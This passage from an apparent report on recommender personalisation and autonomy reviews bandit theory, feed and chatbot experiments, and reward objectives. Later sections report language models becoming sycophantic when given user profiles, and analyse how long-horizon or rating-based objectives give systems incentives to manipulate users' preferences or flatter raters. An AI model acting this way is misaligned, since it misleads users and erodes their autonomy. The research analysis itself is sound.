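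What people say about their interests only partly agrees with what they click. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the two for 698 readers of personalised news. The category a reader clicked most was among their stated interests 77% of the time. But the average overlap between the stated categories and the most-clicked ones was only 0.23, where 1 means identical lists and 0 means no shared categories. For comparison, two lists of five categories that share two have an overlap of 0.25. The stated profiles captured people's main interests but not the variety of their reading, which the paper does not treat as a failure of the profiles. Clicks outside the stated interests might reflect curiosity, impulse or whatever was in the news that day, and the click record does not distinguish between these.

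*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that nobody can infer second-order preferences from behavioural data, and that a recommender designed to respect them would almost have to ask users what they want it to recommend. It quotes an example from Schuster and Lazar, in which someone keeps clicking on headlines about faded celebrities but would prefer not to be drawn to them. The claim is slightly too strong, because such preferences sometimes show in behaviour. A person who sets a daily time limit, unsubscribes from a channel she watches every night or installs software that blocks the app gives fairly good evidence that she does not endorse her own viewing. However, many people with the same wish do none of these things, and their records look just like those of contented viewers.

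### When differences between users replace exploration

The most favourable results for systems that do not experiment concern greedy algorithms. A greedy algorithm that serves only Ruth can get stuck recommending jazz, but a large and diverse group of users may supply the varied data it lacks.

Suppose the app uses a few features of each listener, such as age and the speed of the music they usually play, to predict whether they would enjoy jazz or folk more, and early bad luck makes it underrate folk. It will still predict that some listeners prefer folk, play folk to them and learn from their responses. As its estimate improves, it plays folk to more people. It does this without playing anyone a song that it predicts they will like less than the alternative.

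Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that this works for two options under a condition they call covariate diversity. The expected reward from option i is Xᵀβᵢ, where X is the vector of the user's features and βᵢ contains the unknown weights for that option. The condition requires that, for every vector u, the smallest eigenvalue of

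E[XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}]

is at least some positive number λ₀. The indicator 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} keeps only the users on one side of a dividing line. If u is the difference between the current estimates for folk and jazz, these are the users for whom folk looks better. The eigenvalue measures how much they vary in the direction in which they vary least. So the condition means that however wrong the estimates are, the people who get each option are varied enough to correct them.

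From this, Bastani and colleagues show that each option goes to at least a share λ₀/x² of users, where x is the length of the longest possible feature vector. If λ₀ is 0.05 and x is 1, each genre gets at least 5% of plays. They add a standard assumption that limits how many users are almost indifferent between the options. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, which is the best rate any algorithm can achieve. Going from a thousand users to a million roughly doubles it.

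The condition fails if the model gives each genre a popularity score that is the same for every listener, because a run of bad luck could lower folk's score until jazz looked better for everyone.

*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) requires less variety. It lets an opponent choose the features as unhelpfully as possible, then adds a little random noise to each. If one set of weights applies to all options, the greedy algorithm learns well from the start, though halving the noise roughly quadruples the regret that the guarantee allows. If each option has its own weights, the algorithm also needs a "warm start" of some observations of every option. Without enough of them, in some simple cases it has a constant chance of losing a fixed amount per user forever. The warm start does not have to grow with the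 number of users, but someone has to collect those observations first.

Raghavan and colleagues prove that greedy algorithms perform nearly as well as any algorithm could when there is one shared set of weights and the same kind of noise. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret after a million users would be at most about 100, compared with 1,000 under the earlier guarantee. The harm that a majority's data can do to a minority also essentially disappears. These guarantees fit practical experience. Bastani and colleagues cite a study by Bietti and colleagues in which a greedy algorithm beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets.

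Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) are less optimistic. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* shows that a greedy algorithm can get permanently stuck whenever there is a "decoy", a false model of the rewards that ranks the wrong option best but gives that option's average reward correctly. If a music app correctly estimates that listeners enjoy 60% of jazz tracks, but puts folk at 50% when the true figure is 70%, it will play only jazz and never collect the data that would correct its estimate for folk. Decoys exist in almost all cases of several standard problems in which users' features play no role. When features matter, the outcome depends on how varied users are and whether a fairly simple formula links their features to their responses. However, the chance of getting stuck may be very small.

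### The unusual user

All the favourable results assume that the recorded features capture the relevant differences between people. Suppose one listener in a thousand would love fado, the rest would dislike it, and the recorded features don't distinguish that listener from the others. A greedy algorithm will soon stop playing fado to anyone. If fado would raise the share of songs that listener enjoys from 70% to 100%, the average loss across all listeners is only 0.0003 enjoyed songs per song played, but the fado lover enjoys 300 fewer songs in every thousand.

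This does not count as a loss under the theorems, because the algorithm is judged against the best rule that uses the same features, and that rule would not play her fado either. Kannan and colleagues also say that their analysis gives no guarantee for options that are rarely best, since those hardly affect total regret. That is reasonable for a company that wants good average results, but it is little help to someone for whom one of those options is best.

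Better features would help some unusual users. For the others, the company has to let them search, ask them what they like or occasionally show them something it does not expect them to like. Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm reduces this last kind of exploration on average. It starts without exploring, regularly checks whether its data are varied enough to learn about each option, and explores only if the check fails. At that point, the company could also drop the option in question instead of testing it. However, the check concerns the options in the model, so it would not detect a taste that the features miss.

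### Who pays for other people's data

When differences among users give the system enough data to learn from without testing, nobody has to accept a worse recommendation for the sake of later users. Otherwise, Ruth benefits from test songs that other people had to hear. If half of the 700 listeners who could share a test opt out, the others must each hear two test songs instead of one, while those who opted out still get the improved recommendations.

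Listening to one more song is a trivial burden, and it would be odd to accuse Ruth of exploiting anyone by skipping it. The stakes are higher in medicine, where Kannan and colleagues describe why it may be repugnant to give a patient a drug that doctors think is worse in order to learn something for future patients. Not experimenting can also be unfair. They point out that a lender never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. If it underestimates a group and never lends to anyone in it, the mistake can last indefinitely, and members of that group might welcome an experiment that included them.

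Using data from a past test does not make that test any worse for the people who took part, so throwing the data away would not help them. How a company distributes the next test matters more. It would be hard to defend testing only on customers who use the free version and giving the results only to those who pay. If users with unusual tastes are more likely to opt out, the data will also fit them worse than before. A fair arrangement would spread minor tests widely and ask for volunteers when a test could do real harm.

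### A neutral start for an exercise app

A company could begin by presenting content neutrally, learn each user's preferences and personalise only afterwards. Zhu, Dallal and colleagues (2021), in *Personalization Paradox in Behavior Change Apps*, tried this with an exercise app that let people compare their daily steps with those of others. Looking at someone more active motivates some people, while others do better when they look at someone less active. The researchers wanted an algorithm to learn which comparison suited each person.

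Each day, users saw four artificial profiles and chose one to read in full. The app set the profiles' step counts relative to the user's own. An "upward" set had 10% to 40% more steps, a "downward" set had 10% to 40% fewer, and a mixed set ranged from 20% fewer to 20% more. In the first nine days, everyone got each set three times in random order. For the remaining 12 days, a bandit algorithm chose the sets for one group, while the other group kept getting random sets. Of the 53 people who enrolled, 48 provided enough data to analyse.

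The researchers left out rankings, competition and step goals because these might have pushed people towards upward comparisons and distorted the preferences the algorithm was meant to learn. They acknowledge that this may have considerably weakened the app's power to motivate. Average daily steps fell from 6,617 to 5,869 in the random group and from 5,978 to 5,913 in the personalised group, and the two groups did not differ significantly in steps during the personalised period. Personalisation seemed to increase motivation slightly, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for gender, race and age. The study had no version with competition, so it can't show how much the neutral design reduced motivation.

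It is also doubtful whether the design protected a real preference. During the neutral period, people's choices were not consistent from day to day. In the random group, choices on the mixed days barely correlated with people's questionnaire answers about themselves, and the algorithm eventually tended to give people the opposite of what those answers suggested. Once personalisation began, stable differences between people accounted for 36% of the variation in their choices, compared with 9% in the random group. The higher figure could reflect successful learning, but the algorithm had also narrowed the choices, and someone shown only more active people will consistently choose a more active person.

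Ontañón and Zhu suggest separating the two stages more clearly, so that the app stays neutral until it has a good user model and only then adds features such as competition. But competition may change which comparisons people like, so a preference learned in the neutral stage may no longer hold in the next. Data from the neutral stage cannot show whether this happens. Researchers would need an experiment, such as adding competition for a random half of users and checking whether the old models still predict those users' choices.

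The neutral period was a kind of experiment, since the app randomly varied what people saw to learn from their responses. It was neutral only in that it treated the three kinds of comparison equally. Random selection can still influence people, and someone who found upward comparisons discouraging had to look at them on three of the nine days.

### Whether observing is harmless

The exercise study also shows that observation can affect what it records. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the app's novelty and people's greater awareness of their own activity may have influenced steps in the early days, before participants got used to it. If so, the baseline describes people who knew their steps were being counted. The researchers also made users click several times to open each part of a profile so that they could see which information users were paying attention to, although a single page would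 have been easier to use.

The researchers disguised the study's purpose by collecting unrelated data, such as answers to a personality test, and many participants seemed to believe that the profiles belonged to real people. Psychologists often disguise a study's purpose because participants' knowledge of it can change the result. A commercial app that hid its purpose for the same reason would leave users unable to object.

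People may also change their behaviour because they dislike who might be watching. Ruth might avoid searching for information about an illness if she thinks an insurer could see it, or play respectable music when her family shares the account. The data would then reflect her caution instead of her interests. If the company hides the recording to get more natural data, she cannot choose to be cautious. In both cases, the company affects her control over her own life without recommending anything.

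A rule against open experiments could lead companies to collect more personal data. A company barred from testing whether Ruth likes quiet music in the evening could try to infer it from her location, her messages or the heart rate on her watch. Asking someone one question openly would intrude less than taking four days of screenshots, although Zhao and colleagues point out that people often struggle to explain their own motives when asked. This argument is about incentives and doesn't show that companies behave this way, and many already combine experiments with extensive tracking. Still, anyone who wants to replace experiments with observation should also limit what companies may observe.

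### Which tasks passive data can support

Passive data are usually enough to predict what people will do in a setting that stays much the same. The music app can put Ruth's usual piano albums at the top of her screen on weekday mornings without testing anything, and a keyboard can learn the names she types. Mistakes do little harm, and she can easily correct them.

Data gathered without intervening are often enough for modest changes to options that similar people have already encountered in similar situations. If the old system played folk music 20% of the time and the new one would play it 30% of the time, each folk observation needs a weight of only 1.5. The company should still confirm that listeners' tastes have not changed since the log began.

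For new songs and unusual listeners, passive data can shorten the list of candidates, but the company will need to run a small trial or ask listeners a question to choose among them. It will still need to do this even if it collects more data from people with other tastes.

Passive data are a poor basis for predicting how an unfamiliar intervention will affect a particular person. A record of Ruth's runs contains no response to a guilt message she has never received, and other users' responses give only an average for people like her. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, did predict from logs how preferences would change under a new recommender, but they used simulated users, assumed they knew how preferences lead to choices, and expect the method to need logs from many different systems in real use.

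To find out which of her habits Ruth would like to keep, the company should ask her. Neither more observation nor a better experiment on her behaviour is a good substitute.

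## What experiments with feeds and chatbots have found

The most direct way to find out how personalisation affects people is to remove it for a randomly chosen group and compare them with the rest. Researchers have done this mainly on social media, by replacing personalised feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first, and more recently with chatbots. Personalisation could affect how long people use a service, how satisfied they are, what they see and what they believe. Researchers have to measure each of these separately, because people can spend longer on a feed without being more satisfied, or see different posts without changing their minds.

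### Three months without a personalised feed

During the 2020 US presidential election, Guess and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and left others with the usual personalised one. Researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, took part, but the academics had the final say over what they published. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) that people with the personalised feed spent 73% more time per day than the average US user, while people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the personalised group.

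Joshua Tucker, who co-led the wider project, explains in Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that people who got a chronological feed on Facebook used Instagram more. Some of the time they stopped spending on Facebook went to another app, so a drop in time on one platform can overstate how much people cut down on social media.

The chronological feed also changed which posts people saw. On Facebook, it contained 43% less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends, but also 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources. Such sources supply only 2.6% of an average Facebook feed.

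Even so, the two groups ended up with similar political attitudes. The researchers found no significant difference in political knowledge or in affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. Tucker and his co-leader Talia Stroud suggest that three months may have been too short, that people also get political information elsewhere, or that the platforms had already been around too long. If years of earlier use explain the result, switching an algorithm on for people who have not been using it should have more effect than switching it off.

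### Switching the algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran both experiments at once on X (formerly Twitter). In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, which reorders posts and adds some from accounts the user does not follow. The researchers recruited active US users, about three quarters of whom were already on the algorithmic feed. They randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the study.

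Among the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed engaged more with X and moved towards conservative positions. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Party loyalty, affective polarisation and well-being did not change significantly.

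The other 3,759 people had started on the algorithmic feed. Those who switched to the chronological feed ended up with much the same opinions as those who did not, as on Facebook and Instagram.

The accounts people follow help to explain why switching the algorithm on and switching it off had such different effects. X's algorithm showed people more posts from political activists, and those who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. People who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so their chronological feeds still included posts from them. A smaller group of participants let the researchers record their feeds. In that group, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

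This is good evidence that a feed algorithm can shift opinions and that turning it off does not fully undo its influence. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how much they like to be in control. Such differences could partly explain why switching the algorithm on had a different effect from switching it off. The shift also seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents.

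It is less clear how much personalisation contributed to this effect. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Showing everyone the same additional conservative posts might have had a similar effect. Personalisation may still have contributed, because the algorithm gave the biggest boost to activists from each user's own side.

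### Why a chronological feed is not neutral

Researchers use the chronological feed for comparison because nobody selects its posts to suit a particular user. But ordering posts by time favours accounts that post often. Suppose Ruth follows a newspaper that posts fifty times a day and a cousin who posts once a week. The newspaper will have 350 times as many posts in her chronological feed, whichever she cares about more. This may be one reason news organisations supplied 26.7% of the posts in X's chronological feeds, compared with 11.3% in its algorithmic ones.

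Ruth may also have found many of the accounts she follows through an algorithm that she has since turned off. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) points out that an algorithm can also influence what people post. If angry posts spread further, people may learn to write more of them, which then appear in chronological feeds too.

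A chronological feed does not show what a user would have seen if the algorithm had never existed. When researchers compare it with a personalised feed, they measure the difference between two kinds of influence, and that difference could be small even if both influences are strong. For the same reason, a legal right to a feed without profiling does not give users a fresh start.

### Time spent and satisfaction

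Milli and colleagues also tested whether people like what an engagement-based feed picks for them. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets in each of 806 Twitter users' personalised feeds, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. Each person then answered questions about all of the tweets, shown in random order.

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets in the personalised feed to those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Tweets in the personalised feed also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and made people feel worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own tests had found that the personalised feed kept people on the platform for longer, so time spent was a poor guide to what people wanted, at least for political tweets.

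Giving people what they say they want has a drawback too. Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from tweets the person said they wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed at about the same level. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with a larger supply might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome. The study also covered a single moment, and answering questions about a tweet is different from scrolling past it.

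*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports a more direct test of personalisation on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The researchers gave one group an incentive to turn personalisation off for four weeks and another group an incentive to stop using the app. After the four weeks, the group without personalisation used Douyin less than the control group, reported working or studying more efficiently, and viewed the app more negatively. The group that had stopped using the app showed no significant change in use afterwards, and their mental health was worse. Neither group's opinions became more or less polarised.

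One explanation is that four weeks with a duller feed weakened a habit that a complete break left intact. Another is that Douyin's user models were out of date when personalisation returned, so the videos were less appealing for a while. Either way, the experiment supports the worry that personalised video feeds can keep people watching for longer than is good for their work.

### Reordering a personalised feed

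Some researchers keep the personalised feed and change what it favours. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment that used a language model to detect posts on X expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down people's feeds. The experiment had 1,256 participants, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. After ten days, people's feelings towards the two parties had shifted by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw fewer hostile posts were less polarised.

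Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this approach for much longer, following 9,386 Facebook, Reddit and X users for six months around the 2024 US election. One group kept the platforms' own rankings, and a browser extension gave everyone else one of five alternatives. One alternative moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion and moved down insults and outrage. Another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

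On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it has typically grown over two and a half years in the United States. For an individual, though, the effect is tiny, like moving from the 50th percentile to the 51st.

Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences, especially if their feeds included the extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The researchers found no effect on well-being or news knowledge. They could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the effects might be larger if a platform made the change itself.

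These feeds remained largely personalised, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of personalisation. It does suggest that a platform could make its users slightly less hostile without much reducing the time they spend on it. A platform that did so would be trying to change its users' attitudes, even if for a good purpose, and ordinary users, unlike the participants, would not have agreed to take part in a study.

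### Five days of relationship advice

Chatbots raise different worries. A chatbot that knows a lot about its users might make them feel too close to it, confide more than they intended or accept its suggestions uncritically. Akbulut and colleagues designed their trial to test for these effects and registered their main analyses in advance. The 992 participants each talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days, about topics such as setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships.

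Everyone first filled in a survey about their personality, interests and life, which took a median of 26 minutes. In the control group, the chatbot started fresh each day. In the memory group, it received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. In the survey group, it received a description of the person that a language model had written from their survey answers.

Most of the feared effects did not appear. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, but closeness rose at about the same rate in all three groups. Average closeness ratings were 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey, differences that chance could easily explain. Neither form of personalisation significantly increased people's regret about sharing information or about other decisions they made during the study.

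To test for uncritical acceptance, the researchers asked people to find new uses for a household item and had an AI offer suggestions, some of them impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Those who had used a personalised chatbot did not accept significantly more of the impossible suggestions.

These results rule out large effects better than small ones. The researchers had wanted about 1,140 people to reliably detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, and they could easily have missed a difference half that size. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it is uncertain how much of the growing closeness came from the conversations and how much from other causes, such as answering the same questions every day.

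One planned comparison did favour personalisation. After the trial, people in the survey group were 0.29 standard deviations more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people in the control group. Comfort with asking other people for advice had fallen in the control and memory groups. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a person.

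Other differences came from exploratory analyses, which the researchers did not correct for the large number of comparisons. After five days, people in the memory group accepted an average of about half a plausible suggestion more than those in the control group, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. This could be an early sign of overreliance, but accepting a plausible suggestion is often sensible.

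The researchers also counted personal disclosures, which rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. Yet the groups did not differ in how deep or intimate people said their conversations were. People may have revealed more than they realised, or a chatbot that remembers yesterday's quarrel may prompt small updates that add to the count without making the conversation more intimate. In either case, having some information about a user may help a chatbot with memory collect more for its user model.

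After the first session, people in both personalised groups were also less inclined to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them before they have built up any rapport. This cannot explain the result in the memory group, because the chatbot had no earlier conversations to remember on the first day. The difference was in its written instructions, which covered how to personalise its answers, and the researchers acknowledge that these may explain the gap.

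The instructions stayed in place all week, so they also complicate the other comparisons. Memory is still a good explanation for the faster rise in disclosures, because the memories accumulated from day to day while the instructions did not. The difference in accepted suggestions is harder to explain because the researchers measured it only once, at the end.

Akbulut and colleagues also describe a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which giving a chatbot access to past conversations had no effect on people's social or emotional health but made them more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool. There is little sign so far that memory by itself makes people emotionally dependent, although it may change how they regard the chatbot and how much they tell it.

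### How profiles and memory change the answers

Personal information can considerably change a chatbot's advice, even if users do not notice. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models with no information about the user, with a profile, with memories of earlier conversations, and with both a profile and memories. The profiles covered ten attributes, including age, profession, health and preferences.

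To measure how balanced the advice was, the researchers combined 100 open-ended requests for advice with 50 user profiles. For each combination, they compiled a list of options that would be useful to that person and checked how many the model mentioned. On average across the 13 models, answers included 81% of the useful options when the model had no personal information, 55% when it had memories and 43% when it had a profile. The options the models left out depended partly on the user's gender, age and physical health.

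This matters for autonomy because people cannot choose an option they never hear about. But a shorter list is not always worse. A good adviser also leaves things out, and someone who asks for help choosing a hobby may prefer three well-chosen ideas to fifteen.

Personalisation is harder to defend when it makes a model sycophantic, meaning inclined to agree with its user. Wang and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100, giving low scores to those that abandoned a neutral view to side with the user. The average score fell from 87 without personal information to 67 with memories and 31 with a profile. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest score with a profile, falling from 55.1 to 0.9. When the researchers reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of the answers reversed as well. A user who asked such a model to check an opinion would mostly get the same opinion back.

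The researchers also told models to consider whether the personal information was relevant before answering. This greatly reduced irrelevant references to the user's life, but only partly restored the missing options and the neutrality.

These figures come from a stress test and do not show how often such problems occur in ordinary use. The researchers invented the memories and designed them to elicit unnecessary personalisation. A language model did the scoring, and human checkers agreed with its sycophancy ratings about 85% of the time. Developers have since released newer models.

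The tests did not involve users making decisions, so they cannot show whether people act on the slanted answers. In other experiments that Akbulut and colleagues summarise, sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act considerately in conflicts with others. Together, the findings suggest how a stored profile could affect someone's relationships, but to confirm it, researchers would need to track the same users' profiles, the answers they receive and the decisions they then make. The relationship-advice trial did not do this, because it did not test how often the chatbot took the user's side.

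### Whether a personal message persuades better

A system could also use a profile to change somebody's mind. Akbulut and colleagues describe two sets of experiments with conflicting results. In 2024, Matz and colleagues used ChatGPT to match marketing, political and health messages to people's psychological profiles, such as their personality or ideology. The matched messages had more influence than generic ones, including on how much people were willing to pay or donate.

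In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations with chatbots about political issues. Fitting the arguments to a person's demographics or initial attitude had only a small effect on persuasion. The model's size, how developers trained it after its initial training, and its rhetorical strategy all mattered more.

Both findings could be right. Matz and colleagues partly measured how persuasive people thought a message was, which is different from whether it changed their minds. Personality may also be more useful for persuasion than age or gender. In a conversation, even a chatbot without a profile of the person can respond to what they have just said, so having one adds less.

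Both teams used known traits to predict which arguments would work. Neither tested a system that learns from each person's responses, as the fitness app did with Ruth and the walking app did with diabetes patients. The small effect of demographic targeting therefore offers little reassurance about such systems.

Researchers who measure only how much opinions change cannot tell whether a personalised message gave people a good reason or exploited a fear, so they cannot show whether it reduced anyone's autonomy.

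### What short trials miss

So far, experiments have found that personalised feeds can increase use without making people much more satisfied, and that X's algorithm shifted some political opinions. They have not found that switching to a chronological feed reduces affective polarisation, or that people become more attached to a personalised chatbot than to an ordinary one after a few days of use. Most of these trials were too short to detect effects that build up slowly.

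The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* estimates that changing Facebook's ranking for about six weeks in the 2020 experiments affected affective polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with nationwide growth of 1.1 standard deviations. It argues that if a feed added 0.03 standard deviations every six weeks and none of it faded, the feed would account for all of that growth in under five years. The effects could just as well fade or level off, and the same analysis says there are other reasons to doubt that social media contributed much.

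Users also need time to adapt to a changed algorithm, about three months according to industry evidence cited by Stray and colleagues. Their own trial lasted twice that long, but the X experiment lasted seven weeks and the relationship-advice trial five days.

Trials that change the feeds of a few thousand people cannot show what would happen if everyone's feed changed, because politicians and journalists, for example, might then write differently to suit the new ranking. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine another platform-wide effect. In the model, a chronological feed made political debate on X less segregated, because users spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already followed. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in individual users' polarisation,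 and both results could be true. But the model assumes that people with a chronological feed see only accounts they have retweeted before, so its prediction may not hold on the real platform.

A longer trial would still not show whether people's new opinions or habits were their own. To find out, researchers would have to take the participants whose views shifted while they used X, show them what the algorithm had promoted, and ask what they thought of its influence.

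## Limiting influence through the system's objective

Experiments on feeds and chatbots measure influence after people have used a system for days or months. Designers can try to limit influence in advance by changing the objective, the score that the system learns to maximise. Many objectives contain an influence incentive, meaning that the system can score higher by changing the user, even if nobody at the company wants it to.

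### When changing the user pays

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a system that can either push a man called Bob towards conspiracy theories or do nothing. A push makes Bob a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural preferences. With his natural preferences, Bob scores a push at −100 and doing nothing at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores each further push at +100.

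Suppose the system maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, pushing totals −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing totals 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, the totals are 100 for pushing and 30 for doing nothing, and over ten steps they are 800 and 100. Whenever the system plans more than two steps ahead, its best plan is to convert Bob immediately, even though he strongly objects at the start.

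In symbols, this system maximises

Σₜ R(aₜ; θₜ),

where aₜ is the system's action at step t, θₜ stands for the user's preferences at that step, and R(aₜ; θₜ) is the score that a user with those preferences gives the action. (The full formula also includes the state of the world before and after the action.) Carroll and colleagues let θ cover beliefs and moods as well, because methods that learn from clicks or ratings cannot separate these from preferences.

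The numbers are invented, but a stronger objection than −100 would only delay the result. If Bob scored the first push at −10,000, converting him would still give a higher total score once the plan was 113 steps long, which is less than four months at one step a day. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for users who can change only once. If the user's average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, every optimal plan that is long enough includes the change. Bob's objection could prevent this only if it grew with the length of the plan, but converted Bob could then raise his praise in the same way, so neither could permanently outweigh the other.

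A system that maximises the sum of a user's scores can even act against what every version of that user wants. Suppose a woman scores being left alone at 5 and a push at 0. After one push she scores more generously, giving 25 for being left alone and 20 for another push. She prefers being left alone by the same margin in both states. Yet over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50, while pushing her nine times and then leaving her alone once earns 185. The system pushes her because the first push raises all her later scores, whatever it does next.

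Recommenders that learn to maximise total engagement over many steps have nearly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to maximising the score under the user's final preferences. That objective would be worse in Bob's case, since a single push would turn a score of +10 into +100. Carroll and colleagues suggest that chatbots' tendency to flatter the people who rate them may be an example of this effect.

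### Planning only one step ahead

A system that planned only one step ahead would keep influencing Bob if he were already a conspiracy theorist, but it would have no reason to convert him, because −100 is worse than 10. Some researchers have therefore argued for keeping systems short-sighted.

Some kinds of influence pay immediately, however. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender chooses between ordinary news and clickbait. Clickbait scores higher with a user who still trusts the service, but it leaves the user disillusioned, and later scores fall. To put invented numbers on this, suppose a trusting user gives clickbait 8 and ordinary news 5, while a disillusioned user gives ordinary news only 1. A one-step system picks clickbait. Over ten steps, clickbait followed by ordinary news earns 8 + 9 = 17, against 50 for ordinary news throughout, so a system that plans ten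 steps ahead starts with the news. (It would still slip in clickbait at the last step, when it has no later scores to lose.)

YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon makes the delayed downsides of a recommendation count, but it also gives the system time to influence users in slower ways and be rewarded for it. A company that lengthened the horizon to get rid of clickbait could end up with a recommender that cultivates compulsive viewing. Carroll and colleagues present this as a hypothetical case, and it is an open question whether real recommenders have learned such strategies.

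It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube picked videos by predicting how long the user would watch over the whole session. Each choice looks like a one-step decision, but if the company keeps retraining the predictions on sessions from its latest system, each round improves on the last. Carroll and colleagues show that under ideal conditions, with accurate predictions and users who respond in stable ways, the result is the same as planning the entire session. Real recommenders meet these conditions only roughly. Still, a designer who wants a short-sighted system has to check both what its measure of success covers and how many steps it plans.

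### Influence compared with what

If the planning horizon cannot remove incentives to influence users, the objective has to account for influence directly. This requires a baseline for how a user's preferences would have developed without the system. Nobody can observe that development, so designers have to choose a proxy for it.

The simplest baseline for measuring a system's influence is the user's initial preferences. Any later change then counts as influence, even if the system had nothing to do with it. If a friend lends Ruth some jazz records and she comes to love them, her music app would appear to have changed her taste. This baseline also protects whatever the user wanted on the first day. If somebody installs a news app during a brief obsession with conspiracy theories, the app's influence would be measured against that obsession.

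Using a random recommender as the baseline allows for some change in users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues (2022) compared users' preferences with those they would develop if the system picked content at random. This replaced their ideal comparison, with people who could see and take in all available content and choose freely among it, because no such people exist. Picking at random removes any strategy on the system's part, but the content still influences people. In the paper's simulation, random content made users' tastes drift in a direction opposite to the one in which trained recommenders pushed them.

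Random content even polarises people in some models, such as Dean and Morgenstern's, in which people move towards what they already like and away from what they dislike. Suppose that 70% of a catalogue is commentary from one political party and 30% is cookery. Two users start with affinities of 0.1 and −0.1 for the commentary, and both watch the same hundred randomly chosen programmes, 70 of them political. If the users are as impressionable as Ruth in the earlier example (η = 0.1), their affinities end up at about 0.98 and −0.98. A recommender that drove them equally far apart would be measured as having no influence against this baseline.

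A third option is an inactive system. A chatbot coach can stay silent, but a feed has to show something, so it is unclear what inaction would mean for a feed. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction because a recommender that ranked items by users' votes might show it by default, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who study social media have used chronological feeds, other recommenders and no platform at all as baselines. A company that chooses the baseline itself can pick one that makes its influence look small, such as last year's version of its algorithm.

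Even where inaction is easy to define, it may be a bad standard. Kanwal and Tran point out that a baseline without intervention is not enough when a person's current course reflects addiction, violence or discrimination. For educational software, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor.

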